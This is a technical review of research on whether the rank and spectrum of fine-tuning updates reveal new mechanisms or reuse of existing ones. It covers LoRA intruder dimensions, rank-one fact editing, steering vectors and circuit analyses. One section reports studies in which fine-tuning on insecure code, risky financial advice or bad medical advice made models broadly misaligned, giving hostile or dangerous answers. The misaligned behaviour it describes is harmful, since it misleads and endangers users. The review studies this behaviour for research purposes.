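| One direction | Random | Intruders in every matrix, at a median of s = 0.500 |
| 16 directions | Random | Intruders at about three times that strength |
| One direction | Along the leading pretrained directions | No intruders at any strength |
| Many directions | Along the leading pretrained directions | No intruders at any strength |
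| One direction | Along pretrained directions in the bulk of the spectrum | A new outlier at about s = 0.50, but never an intruder |

With 16 random directions, each has a quarter of the strength, so a simple calculation predicts that intruders will appear at four times the original value of s. They appeared at a slightly lower value because the 16 directions don't behave independently and only one has to cross the threshold.

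The last row is the most useful for telling strength from novelty. If an update raises a pretrained direction's singular value from 1 to 11 in a matrix whose largest was 10, that direction now ranks first but hasn't turned. An update can therefore produce a large new singular value without a new direction, but an intruder requires both.

The same two factors, strength and alignment, explained why leading pretrained vectors survived fine-tuning in the models that Yu and colleagues studied.

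The random updates involved no learning but still produced intruders in every matrix, so an intruder alone doesn't show that fine-tuning built a new mechanism. The aligned updates show that the absence of intruders is also weak evidence that nothing new was built. For example, an update could connect the second-strongest pretrained input direction to the strongest output direction, a pairing the old matrix didn't have. The affected output vectors would still be blends of two old ones, and such blends don't count as intruders at the usual threshold of 0.5.

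### Why full fine-tuning has almost no intruders

The theory also helps to explain why full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders. Xie and Alanwar trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data as their LoRA adapters. Measured by participation ratio, the updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest part of each update outside the leading pretrained directions had a median strength of 0.005 of the threshold in Qwen and 0.008 in Llama, which is between 100 and 200 times too weak to create an intruder.

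Xie and Alanwar attribute the contrast to spreading, saying that LoRA puts comparable energy into at most r directions. But spreading alone can't account for a factor of 100 to 200. An update with a participation ratio of 385 must hold at least 1/385 of its energy in its top direction, so that direction's strength is at least 1/√385, or about a twentieth, of the update's norm. If that strength is only 0.005 of the threshold, the norm of the entire update is at most about a tenth of the threshold, and the update would have been too weak even with all its energy in one direction.

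This estimate is rough because it combines medians and ignores any stronger part of the update along the leading pretrained directions. Still, the fully fine-tuned updates must have been either smaller than the LoRA updates or much better aligned with the pretrained directions, as well as more spread out.

LoRA updates tend to stay concentrated even when the allowed rank is high. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters on RoBERTa models with rank r from 1 up to the full width of the layer. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than r. This fits the theory, because an adapter with nominal rank 256 can still put enough strength into one direction to cross the threshold.

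The task may also contribute to the concentration. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) took finished LoRA solutions and kept optimising the whole update matrix without a rank cap. In the resulting updates, 99% of the energy lay in 5 to 8 directions on MNLI and in 25 to 62 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes. Ordinary full fine-tuning might give different numbers, because this search started from LoRA solutions and used a method that pushes weak singular values to zero.

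### Changing the strength but not the task

In Mistral-7B, the number of intruders depends heavily on the learning rate. If each intruder marked a new mechanism, we would expect the number to depend mainly on what the model has to learn. This table gives the results for rank-256 adapters trained on the same maths data.

| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
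| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

The original adapter used a learning rate of 0.0002. Its median measured threshold was 0.65, so intruders typically appeared when only 65% of the update had been added. At half that rate, the median rose to 1.49, with no loss of maths accuracy.

Halving the learning rate also reduced forgetting, which Xie and Alanwar measured as the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text after fine-tuning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. It rose by 4.71 at the original rate and by 1.12 at half that rate. In Qwen, where the updates were already well below the threshold, halving the rate made little difference to maths or forgetting.

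The highest learning rates produced the most intruders and badly damaged the model. At rates of 0.0004 and 0.0008, adding a tenth of the update raised perplexity by more than half.

In the RoBERTa runs by Shuttleworth and colleagues, intruders disappeared at high ranks, but the learning rate also fell as the rank rose, so either change could explain the result. Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate fixed and found the reverse in Mistral, where the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49% at rank 8 to 66% at rank 64 and 91% at rank 256. A tight rank cap therefore isn't what produces intruders in this model. Changing LoRA's scaling factor from α/r to the larger α/√r also raised the share at rank 64, from 66% to 96%.

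The training data made some difference. Rank-256 Mistral adapters had intruders in 91% of matrices after maths training, 79% after code, 68% after chat and 61% after summarisation. But the choice of model mattered far more. In Llama 3.1, the shares for code, chat and summarisation were between 1% and 5%. A lower threshold or a stronger update in Mistral is a much simpler explanation for this gap than new machinery, which summarisation is unlikely to require in most of Mistral's matrices but almost none of Llama's.

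### Forgetting above and below the threshold

Strength also affects forgetting, so Xie and Alanwar tested whether crossing the threshold does more damage than an equally large change elsewhere. They divided each model's matrices into those above their predicted thresholds and those below. They then scaled up the updates in one group at a time, matching the total Frobenius norm.

In this test, 221 of Mistral's 224 matrices were above the threshold and only three were below it. Changing the 221 raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while changing the other three raised it to 39. The test therefore compares damage throughout the network with damage in three places.

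Qwen had a more balanced split, with 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below. Perplexity rose by 4.20 for the first group and 2.69 for the second, a ratio of about 1.6, compared with about 1.5 in Llama. Xie and Alanwar consider these ratios conservative because matching the norms pushed some of the weaker updates over their own thresholds. The balanced tests therefore support a link between crossing the threshold and forgetting, but a much weaker one than the Mistral figures suggest.

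They also measured how far they could scale up an adapter before perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value. Across 16 adapters, this scale had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median strength at which intruders appeared. Some of that correlation is expected, since an adapter with a larger update will reach both points sooner.

The theory was more useful for choosing how strong an update should be. For the rank-256 Mistral adapter, Xie and Alanwar reduced LoRA's scaling factor in each matrix so that the top direction would end at 70% of its threshold. This cut forgetting by 62% without hurting maths performance. But reducing the factor by the average amount in every matrix worked about as well, so the update's overall strength seems to have mattered more than each matrix's exact threshold.

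### Telling learned directions from random ones

Real intruders could still be meaningful, because the theory uses only strengths and overlaps, and a learned direction can have the same strength and the same low overlaps as a random one. Some intruders evidently do matter for the task, since shrinking them in the lowest-rank adapters reduced accuracy considerably. The theory can't distinguish intruders that carry a new computation from those that strengthen an old one.

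It also doesn't explain how training determines the strength of the top direction. The critical strength $\bar\theta$ comes from the pretrained matrix, but $\sigma_1(BA)$ is known only after training, so a forecast has to use the value from an earlier run. Most of the adapters in the main tests also came from a single training recipe, with one run each.

The theory also describes only typical random directions, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for every update. Wedin's theorem does give a guarantee for the leading subspace, but only if the update is weak compared with the gap between neighbouring singular values. Xie and Alanwar had hoped that at least 30% of matrices would meet this condition. None did in any of the 9,840 scans, because the gaps in real language models are too small. A trained update could therefore rotate the leading directions in ways that the random case doesn't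 predict.

A further test would be to train LoRA adapters on data that contains little to learn, such as text with its words in random order, and count the intruders. Altaf found that full fine-tuning on scrambled text gave unusually concentrated updates, which cross a threshold most easily. If these adapters had as many intruders as adapters trained on real text at the same update strength, the count would not be evidence of learning.

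Testing an individual intruder requires a different control. Researchers could replace the part of a LoRA update that writes along the intruder with an equally strong part that writes along a random direction, leaving the rest of the update unchanged. If forgetting stayed the same but the new skill disappeared, the skill would depend on the intruder's particular direction and not just on its strength.

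## The case that rank by itself says nothing about mechanism

Random rank-one spikes create intruders without any learning. An update of very high rank can also leave a model's computation exactly the same, while a rank-one update can add a computation the model lacked. Rank alone therefore can't show whether an update built something new or reused what the model already had, however carefully researchers measure it.

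Constructed examples are enough to prove that much. They can't show that ordinary fine-tuning produces such updates, which takes experiments.

### High rank with no change in function

An attention head uses two matrices to copy information. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses each input into a short vector, often 128 numbers long, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result to full length again. With inputs as rows, as papers on attention usually write them, the head's output is

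$$P X W_V W_O,$$

where X holds the inputs and P records how much each position draws on the others. Take any invertible 128 × 128 matrix R, replace $W_V$ with $W_V R$, and replace $W_O$ with $R^{-1}W_O$. The R and its inverse cancel, so the head gives the same output on every possible input. Yet the value matrix has changed by

$$\Delta W_V = W_V R - W_V = W_V(R - I),$$

which has rank 128, the full width of the head, for almost any R.

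*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this invariance and concludes that only the product $W_V W_O$ can be identified from a head's output. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that the invariance applies separately to each head in a layer. A layer with 32 such heads can therefore have a value-matrix update of rank 4096 without any change in its output.

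The other spectral tests fail here too. A random rotation R leaves the singular values of $W_V$ unchanged but turns its output vectors to random directions in the head's 128-dimensional space. The largest cosine between a rotated vector and any of the original vectors is typically about 0.25, so nearly all the rotated vectors would count as intruders at a threshold of 0.5.

Reordering an MLP's neurons also leaves its outputs unchanged, but the rank of the update can vary widely. Swapping two neurons gives each matrix an update of rank one, the minimum for a nonzero update. In an MLP with 11,008 neurons and 4096 inputs, moving every neuron along by one place almost certainly gives the input matrix an update of rank 4096, the maximum possible.

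Fine-tuning is unlikely to make pure changes of this sort, because the loss doesn't vary along them and so the gradient has no component in those directions. Adam's rescaling, weight decay and rounding can add some movement in those directions, but it's unclear how much.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats two products as the canonical description of a head: $W_V W_O$, and the query matrix times the transposed key matrix, which determines where the head attends. Measuring the change in these products removes the ambiguity that R creates. (The ambiguity is already smaller for queries and keys in models with rotary position encodings, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026).) But the rank of the change still doesn't show whether the model built something new, because simply strengthening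 a head's output changes $W_V W_O$ by a matrix of rank 128.

### Writing something new with rank one

Suppose a matrix W should return a new output v for a particular input k, which researchers call a key. It currently returns Wk, so the update has to supply the difference, v − Wk. The smallest update that does this ignores every input at right angles to k:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

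This is one output vector times one input vector, so its rank is one. Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), k has length one, and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to itself. A key that partly overlaps with k gets part of the edit. For example, the old matrix left (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, and the new one sends it to (0, 1.4).

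Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this idea to change single facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They first traced where the model recalls facts and found that middle-layer MLPs matter most when processing the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME, averages an MLP's internal activations at that token over several short contexts and uses the result as the key. It then searches for an output vector v that makes the model predict the new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle.

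Real keys overlap, so ROME replaces the smallest update with the one that least disturbs the outputs for typical keys:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The matrix C records how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. If C is the identity, this reduces to the simple formula. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the required answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

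Later work found the edits much shallower than that score suggests. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) attributes most of the apparent success of such methods to shortcuts, which fail when a question negates the edited fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studies edited models that revert to the original fact, and partly prevents this by ablating certain later attention heads that reintroduce it. Rephrasing a prompt can also shift the subject's key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) suggests this is why ROME generalises poorly when it edits higher layers. A shifted key gets only part of the edit, as (0.6, 0.8) does in the example.

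The old facts also seem to survive. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. For each combination of method and model, they trained one mask that sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited matrix's weights to zero. The masks made the models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of the edits they weren't trained on. A mask trained on other facts can't have supplied those answers, so the model must still have had them. They conclude that the edit writes an exaggerated signal, and that later attention layers attend to this signal at the expense of the original fact.

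### Whether a stored fact is a mechanism

A rank-one edit adds content that the model lacked, but it is less clear whether it adds a mechanism. Returning v for k is a computation only in a minimal sense, and the model already had machinery for looking up facts about a subject and moving them to the end of the prompt. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) finds that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the edited answer, with a similar pattern across models. ROME changes only an MLP matrix, so that attention machinery existed before the edit. A factual edit is therefore better described as adding an entry to an existing lookup process than as building a new process.

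A rank-one update can also connect existing components. Suppose an early attention head writes along some direction whenever a sentence is a question, and a later head doesn't use that direction. A rank-one change to the later head's query matrix can make it attend to different words in questions. Linking the two heads counts as construction, so a low rank can't rule out a new circuit.

Every ROME edit has rank one, whatever fact it changes, so the rank can't identify the fact. But *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that the update's input direction can reveal the edited subject, because ROME's formula builds that direction from the subject's key.

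### Adapters that act like a constant vector

Other low-rank updates look much more like reuse. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks whose lesson the training data never states outright. One task trained the model to choose the riskier of two options, without labelling which was riskier. Afterwards, the model could describe itself as a risk-taker.

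In one experiment, researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on a single MLP matrix in one layer and recorded what it added to that layer's output at 40 token positions. Twenty came from a training example and twenty from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1. The adapter could have written in 64 directions but used essentially one, even on the unrelated text.

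Next they trained a constant steering vector to replace the adapter. On the risk task, they added it to the layer's output at the last token before the answer. On the other two tasks, where a codename stood for a city or a function, they added it only at the codename. These vectors did as well as the adapters on all three tasks. Vectors extracted from the adapters also worked, though less reliably.

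In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) started with a rank-one adapter on one MLP matrix. They trained models to take risks, to write insecure code, or to trick a partner into saying a target word, then measured how often the models could report what they had learned.

| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
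|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Constant vector taken from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Constant vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-one scores come from the best layer for each task, which inflates them slightly, but on the simpler tasks they are close to the scores of the far larger adapter.

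A constant vector added at every token doesn't need a weight update. It is a bias, a fixed set of numbers added to a layer's output, so a model could learn it with ΔW = 0, which has rank zero. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only such vectors, using reinforcement learning on maths problems, and got gains similar to full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset.

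Wang and colleagues explain such results by reuse: the model already represents a concept such as risk, and training pushes its activations towards that representation. For the model trained to be cautious, the vector pointed towards output words such as "cautious" and "lowering", which supports their view. Results on the function task fit less well, because vectors from different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed from the vector one would expect, the real function's activations minus those of its codename. Many different vectors may have the same effect on later layers. If so, finding one that works doesn't identify the representation it uses.

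A steering vector may do more than amplify features the network already has, although *Bias-Only Adaptation* adopts the working assumption that it can't. In an earlier example, shifting a unit's threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 turned OR into AND, and a bias can make that shift. Wang and colleagues also found a constant vector that produced conditional behaviour. Added at the last token, it made the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on held-out examples of the training task. The effect disappeared when they restored the last token's original attention queries. The vector evidently worked by changing the queries, and it's hard to say whether that re-weights an old computation or creates a new one.

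The term "rank one" can also make a change sound smaller than it is. The adapter in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* has rank one in each matrix, but it covers seven matrices in every layer, so it has 448 separate directions. It recovered 73% of full fine-tuning's gain on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The 448 directions leave ample room for a computation spanning many layers, which the rank of any single matrix wouldn't reveal.

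### Broad misalignment at different ranks

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it broadly misaligned, so that it gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. A popular explanation is that the model already contains something like a malicious persona, and that a tightly constrained update can bring out this persona more easily than it can teach the narrow skill.

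Very small updates can cause misalignment. Turner and colleagues introduced a version of the experiment with a single rank-one adapter, and *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training on risky financial advice. A sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training was supposed to be a sign of the misalignment in the weights, but it did not reproduce reliably. It appeared the first time the model was trained on the risky advice, but not in later phases, when the model was trained on safe advice and then on risky advice again.

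A single vector doesn't seem to capture an adapter's whole effect. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, a blog post, describes rank-4 and rank-32 adapters on single layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Several of the adapters caused broad misalignment, but vectors extracted from them had to be scaled up to 20 to 150 times their natural size to cause it too, and they left the model less coherent. Oddly, the rank-32 adapters acted more like a single direction than the rank-4 ones did.

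If constrained training brings out a persona, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter of very low rank would learn too little to change the model and one of very high rank could learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested this at the research organisation FAR.AI by training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank rose, while average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50.

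This fits the prediction only loosely. The misalignment rate was about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one asking for the model's wish and one asking how to make a quick buck. Other questions showed different patterns, and some misalignment remained at high ranks. Above rank 192, Cundy had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits to fit them in memory, so those runs differ from the others in precision as well as rank. Models that had learned the task better also answered in code more often, and the scoring tended to discard those answers as incoherent.

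Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, sampled 800 answers at each rank and found no such peak in the general-purpose version of the same model.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

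Full fine-tuning on the same data left broad misalignment near zero. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter uses a persona the model already had, while full fine-tuning builds a dedicated circuit for insecure code. If they are right, this case matches the first two readings, which associate low rank with reuse and high rank with construction.

But these runs used one seed each, and every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so the runs can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of how far training went. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and caused no more misalignment than a control trained on secure code. That resembles the left side of Cundy's curve, so the rank at which misalignment peaks may depend on the learning rate. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed low at every rank.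 Drake and Eberstadt also infer the dedicated circuit from indirect evidence and don't trace its components.

The pattern does not hold for bad medical advice. Full fine-tuning on it made about 22% of answers misaligned, and rank-32 LoRA made 25% to 28% misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt truncated the full update, misalignment returned gradually as they kept more directions, so the effect was spread over many of them. They also computed a persona direction by subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Removing this direction while the model ran cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made no difference. If the direction belongs to a persona the model already had, this high-rank update works partly by reuse.

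How much of the persona existed before fine-tuning is disputed. A direction from one Qwen model produced misaligned answers in others that shared only its pretraining, but at a rate of only 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment directions from different training sets. In an Olmo model, the medical and financial directions had a cosine of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. There may be several such directions, each partly created by its own training data. The rank of an update doesn't show whether fine-tuning used one existing direction or partly created several.

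### A new feature from a single gradient step

In one well-studied setting, a low-rank update is the signature of construction. Take a network with one hidden layer of p neurons and random weights,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x),$$

where σ is the activation function. Train the first layer for one step on n examples $x_j$ with target values $y_j$. Apart from constants, the step moves neuron i by

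$$\frac{a_i}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j\,\sigma'(w_i \cdot x_j)\,x_j \;\approx\; \mu\, a_i\, v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j x_j.$$

The approximation replaces the slope σ′, which varies from example to example, with its average μ. Every neuron then moves along the same direction v, by an amount proportional to its $a_i$, so the update is close to a rank-one matrix. If the target depends on the input only through one hidden direction, then with enough data v points roughly along that direction. Nearly all the neurons now respond to it, although none were tuned to it in the random network.

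*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that this approximation holds for large networks, and that a large enough learning rate should make the new direction stand out as a spike in the weight matrix. But a visible spike isn't enough to show feature learning. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) notes that with step sizes up to about √p, the network still can't learn more than a linear approximation of the target, and that feature learning needs step sizes of about p.

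Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, show how much one step can add. At a constant learning rate, the spike carries only the linear part of the target. When the learning rate grows with the amount of data, several spikes appear in the matrix of neuron outputs, each matching a different polynomial feature. A short expansion shows where they come from. If the step adds $a_i s$ to a neuron's input t, where s is the strength of the learned direction in x, the neuron computes

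$$\sigma(t + a_i s) = \sigma(t) + a_i s\,\sigma'(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2 s^2\,\sigma''(t) + \dots$$

The terms in s, s² and so on vary differently across the neurons, so the next layer can use them separately. A nearly rank-one change to the weights can therefore give the network several new features.

These networks start from random weights, so they have nothing useful to reuse. In a pretrained model, an equally sharp rank-one step might strengthen a direction the model already used. The starting weights distinguish the two cases, and ΔW doesn't contain them.

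### What a controlled comparison would need

Rank can still be useful as statistical evidence. Height predicts age quite well among children from the same school, even though it doesn't determine age. Similarly, if researchers fixed the architecture, the amount of data, the optimiser and the size of the update, models that had built something new might tend to have higher-rank updates than models that had reused something.

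Rank can affect results in a fixed set-up. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour, testing LoRA ranks from 32 to 256 with the same scaling factor. The models' behaviour drifted at every rank, but their explanations fit the new behaviour better than the original only at the higher ranks. But the rank-256 adapter had eight times as many trainable parameters as the rank-32 one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rank. It also concerns a chosen rank limit, not the rank that training reaches without a limit.

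A proper test needs models whose training history is known. Researchers could pretrain two small models from the same random weights on almost the same text. Both texts would include questions about an invented rule for transforming strings, always after a trigger phrase. One text would give the correct answers, while the other would shuffle those answers among the questions so that the model couldn't learn the rule. Researchers would then use full fine-tuning to teach both models the rule without the trigger, with the same examples in the same order. The first model could reuse its old mechanism, but the second would have to build one. Researchers would need to use ablation to check that the first model did reuse its old mechanism, since it might build a new one instead.

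Holding everything else fixed is hard, because the model that has to build the rule will probably need more steps and larger weight changes. If both models train for the same number of steps, their updates will differ in size, but if researchers match the size, the models may differ in how well they have learned. Researchers would therefore have to record rank throughout training and compare the models both at equal update norm and at equal loss. For attention, they should measure the change in the products of matrices, so that a change of basis doesn't count. With enough rules, seeds and model sizes, they could check whether rank predicts construction better than update norm alone.

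Even a real difference in rank might be too small to show whether an individual model built the rule. Suppose 80% of the models that built the rule had high-rank updates, compared with 60% of those that reused it. If a model was equally likely to have done either, finding that its update had high rank would raise the probability that it built the rule from 50% to only 57%.

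## Checking the spectrum against circuits and representations

Rank can't prove how a model works, but it might still correlate with what ordinary fine-tuning builds. To find out, researchers need to measure both the weights and what the components do in the same model. Turkoglu and colleagues took a step toward this by relating subspace overlap to feature similarity. Few of the studies that look further inside the model measure both equally well.

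### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has little to build if the pretrained model can already do the task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses arithmetic tasks that the pretrained models did badly. On one task, adding and subtracting numbers up to 300, rank-32 LoRA raised accuracy from 18.3% to 80.5%.

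They traced a circuit at several points during training. Their method compares each problem with an altered version, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. It uses gradients to estimate how much each connection (edge) between components (nodes) contributes to the difference in output, then keeps the strongest 5% of edges.

Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, and new nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing the connections between components. This sounds like construction, since linking components that never worked together builds something new.

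The counts are weaker evidence than they seem. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its many edges does, so nodes will look more stable than edges. An edge can also enter the circuit because an existing connection became slightly stronger and crossed the 5% cut-off. The first circuit comes from a model that gets four in five problems wrong, so it can reproduce that model's outputs faithfully without being a circuit for arithmetic.

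Wang, Hu and colleagues also used IA3, which only multiplies some of the model's existing activations by learned numbers. IA3 changed fewer nodes and edges than LoRA did, but it still produced what they class as new circuits. If rescaling can produce a "new" circuit, a changed set of edges doesn't show whether fine-tuning built something or only re-weighted what was already there.

IA3 changed the circuits less than LoRA did, even though its updates to the key and value matrices almost certainly had a much higher rank. Rescaling a full-rank matrix, as both IA3 and HYPERADAPT do, usually amounts to a high-rank update. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the smaller change in the circuits to IA3 having fewer trainable parameters.

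They found "highly similar" trends in circuit change under LoRA and full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning usually produces updates of far higher rank. This is some evidence against a close link between rank and new circuits. But they compared how much the circuits changed, not whether the two methods produced the same circuits, and they didn't measure the updates' spectra.

CircuitLoRA uses circuit changes to decide where LoRA should have more rank. It gives rank 32 to the five layers whose edges changed most and rank 8 to the rest. The table shows accuracy on two of the tasks.

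| Method | Share of parameters trained | Sums and differences up to 300 | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5% | 92.7% |
| Extra rank in five random layers | 0.72% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Extra rank in the five layers with most edge change | 0.72% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.2% | 91.5% |

Choosing layers by edge change beat choosing them at random by 5 and 10 points, which suggests that the circuits show where extra capacity helps. However, the chosen layers also had higher learning rates on these tasks. For sequences, they trained at 0.0005 or 0.0006, compared with 0.0003 elsewhere, and the listed settings include no similar increase for the random layers. Higher rank also adds trainable parameters, so even a gain at equal learning rates wouldn't show that a new computation needed a higher-rank update.

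Circuits can change a great deal even when the model learns nothing new. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeatedly removed the weakest edges from a circuit and trained a low-rank adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those a standard search found in the unmodified models. The same pruning without weight updates gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so the adapter accounted for most of the reduction.

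Ordinary LoRA training doesn't prune the circuit, so it may not shrink circuits in this way. Still, the experiment shows that a low-rank update can move a behaviour onto far fewer connections. Much of the original mechanism remained. In one well-studied task, where the model works out which of two people received something, 17 of the 24 attention heads in the condensed circuit had roles that researchers had already documented.

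### Inherited attention and new associations

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what fine-tuning keeps. It examines how two language models classify PowerShell scripts, which automate tasks on Windows computers, as malicious or harmless. Unlike Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct had extra training on cybersecurity text. The main test used 293 pairs of malicious and harmless scripts that contain the same suspicious commands.

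In Foundation-Sec, Fetterman traced a route from one attention head in the first layer to three heads in layer 12. Intervening on the activations along this route cut the model's average margin in favour of "malicious" by 77%, from 4.71 to 1.10. Intervening on a group of four heads in layer 12 cut it by 81%. Each intervention reversed the verdict in only 87 pairs, so the rest of the model also contributes.

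Llama uses the same early head and the same later layer, although different heads dominate in that layer. Fetterman concludes that security training concentrated an existing route and didn't create a new detector. The training added associations between particular commands and the verdict, mostly through the MLP layers. For one family of commands, replacing the command's name with a neutral average raised Foundation-Sec's malicious score by 1.13 and lowered Llama's by 1.60.

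"Inherited" is a reasonable inference, but the comparison doesn't test it directly. Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct descend separately from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The simplest explanation for a shared route is that both models got it from that base, which researchers could confirm by tracing the route there. They would also need to subtract the base model's weights from Foundation-Sec's to get its update. Fetterman compares circuits and behaviour, not spectra, so the study can't show whether the update's spectrum would have suggested reuse.

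Medical models show a similar division between attention and MLP layers, this time in the weights. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning mainly wrote new directions into the MLP layers and amplified existing ones in the attention heads. Activation patching also showed that matching regions of the pretrained and fine-tuned models did similar jobs.

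For attention, the weights and the patching results both suggest reuse. The MLP layers are harder to interpret because their weights contain new directions, but the regions seem to function much as they did before fine-tuning. Both studies are consistent with earlier evidence on factual edits, which change an MLP matrix and rely on attention mechanisms the model already had.

The weight changes also matter much more in some models than in others. When Tanwar and colleagues subtracted the shifts they attribute to medical fine-tuning, average accuracy on medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3% in a Llama model, but only from 79.3% to 78.9% in a Phi model.

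### New directions in the activations

In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) asked whether LoRA creates new directions in a model's activations or reshapes old ones. Their test task was word-sense disambiguation, such as deciding whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. A direction is useful for this task if the activations for one sense lie further along it than those for the other.

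Using causal tests and geometric comparisons, they found that LoRA learned new directions of this kind in the middle layers, concentrated at the token positions that matter most for the task. They call this "subspace extension", and it could explain why the tuned models do well on text like their training data but transfer poorly to other domains.

This is evidence against treating low rank as a sign of reuse, since these were LoRA updates. It is less clear that the model built a new way to tell word senses apart. The pretrained model may already have distinguished them in a form that its later layers didn't use for this task, and the adapter may have copied that distinction into a new direction. If so, the adapter would have added a connection to a computation the model already had.

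Wang, He and Ling also used their findings to redesign LoRA, concentrating its capacity in the layers they had identified. The redesign improved performance within and across domains without a larger training budget. But it also encouraged "rank diversity" and adjusted the model's answer tokens, so the improvement alone doesn't confirm that those layers were the right ones.

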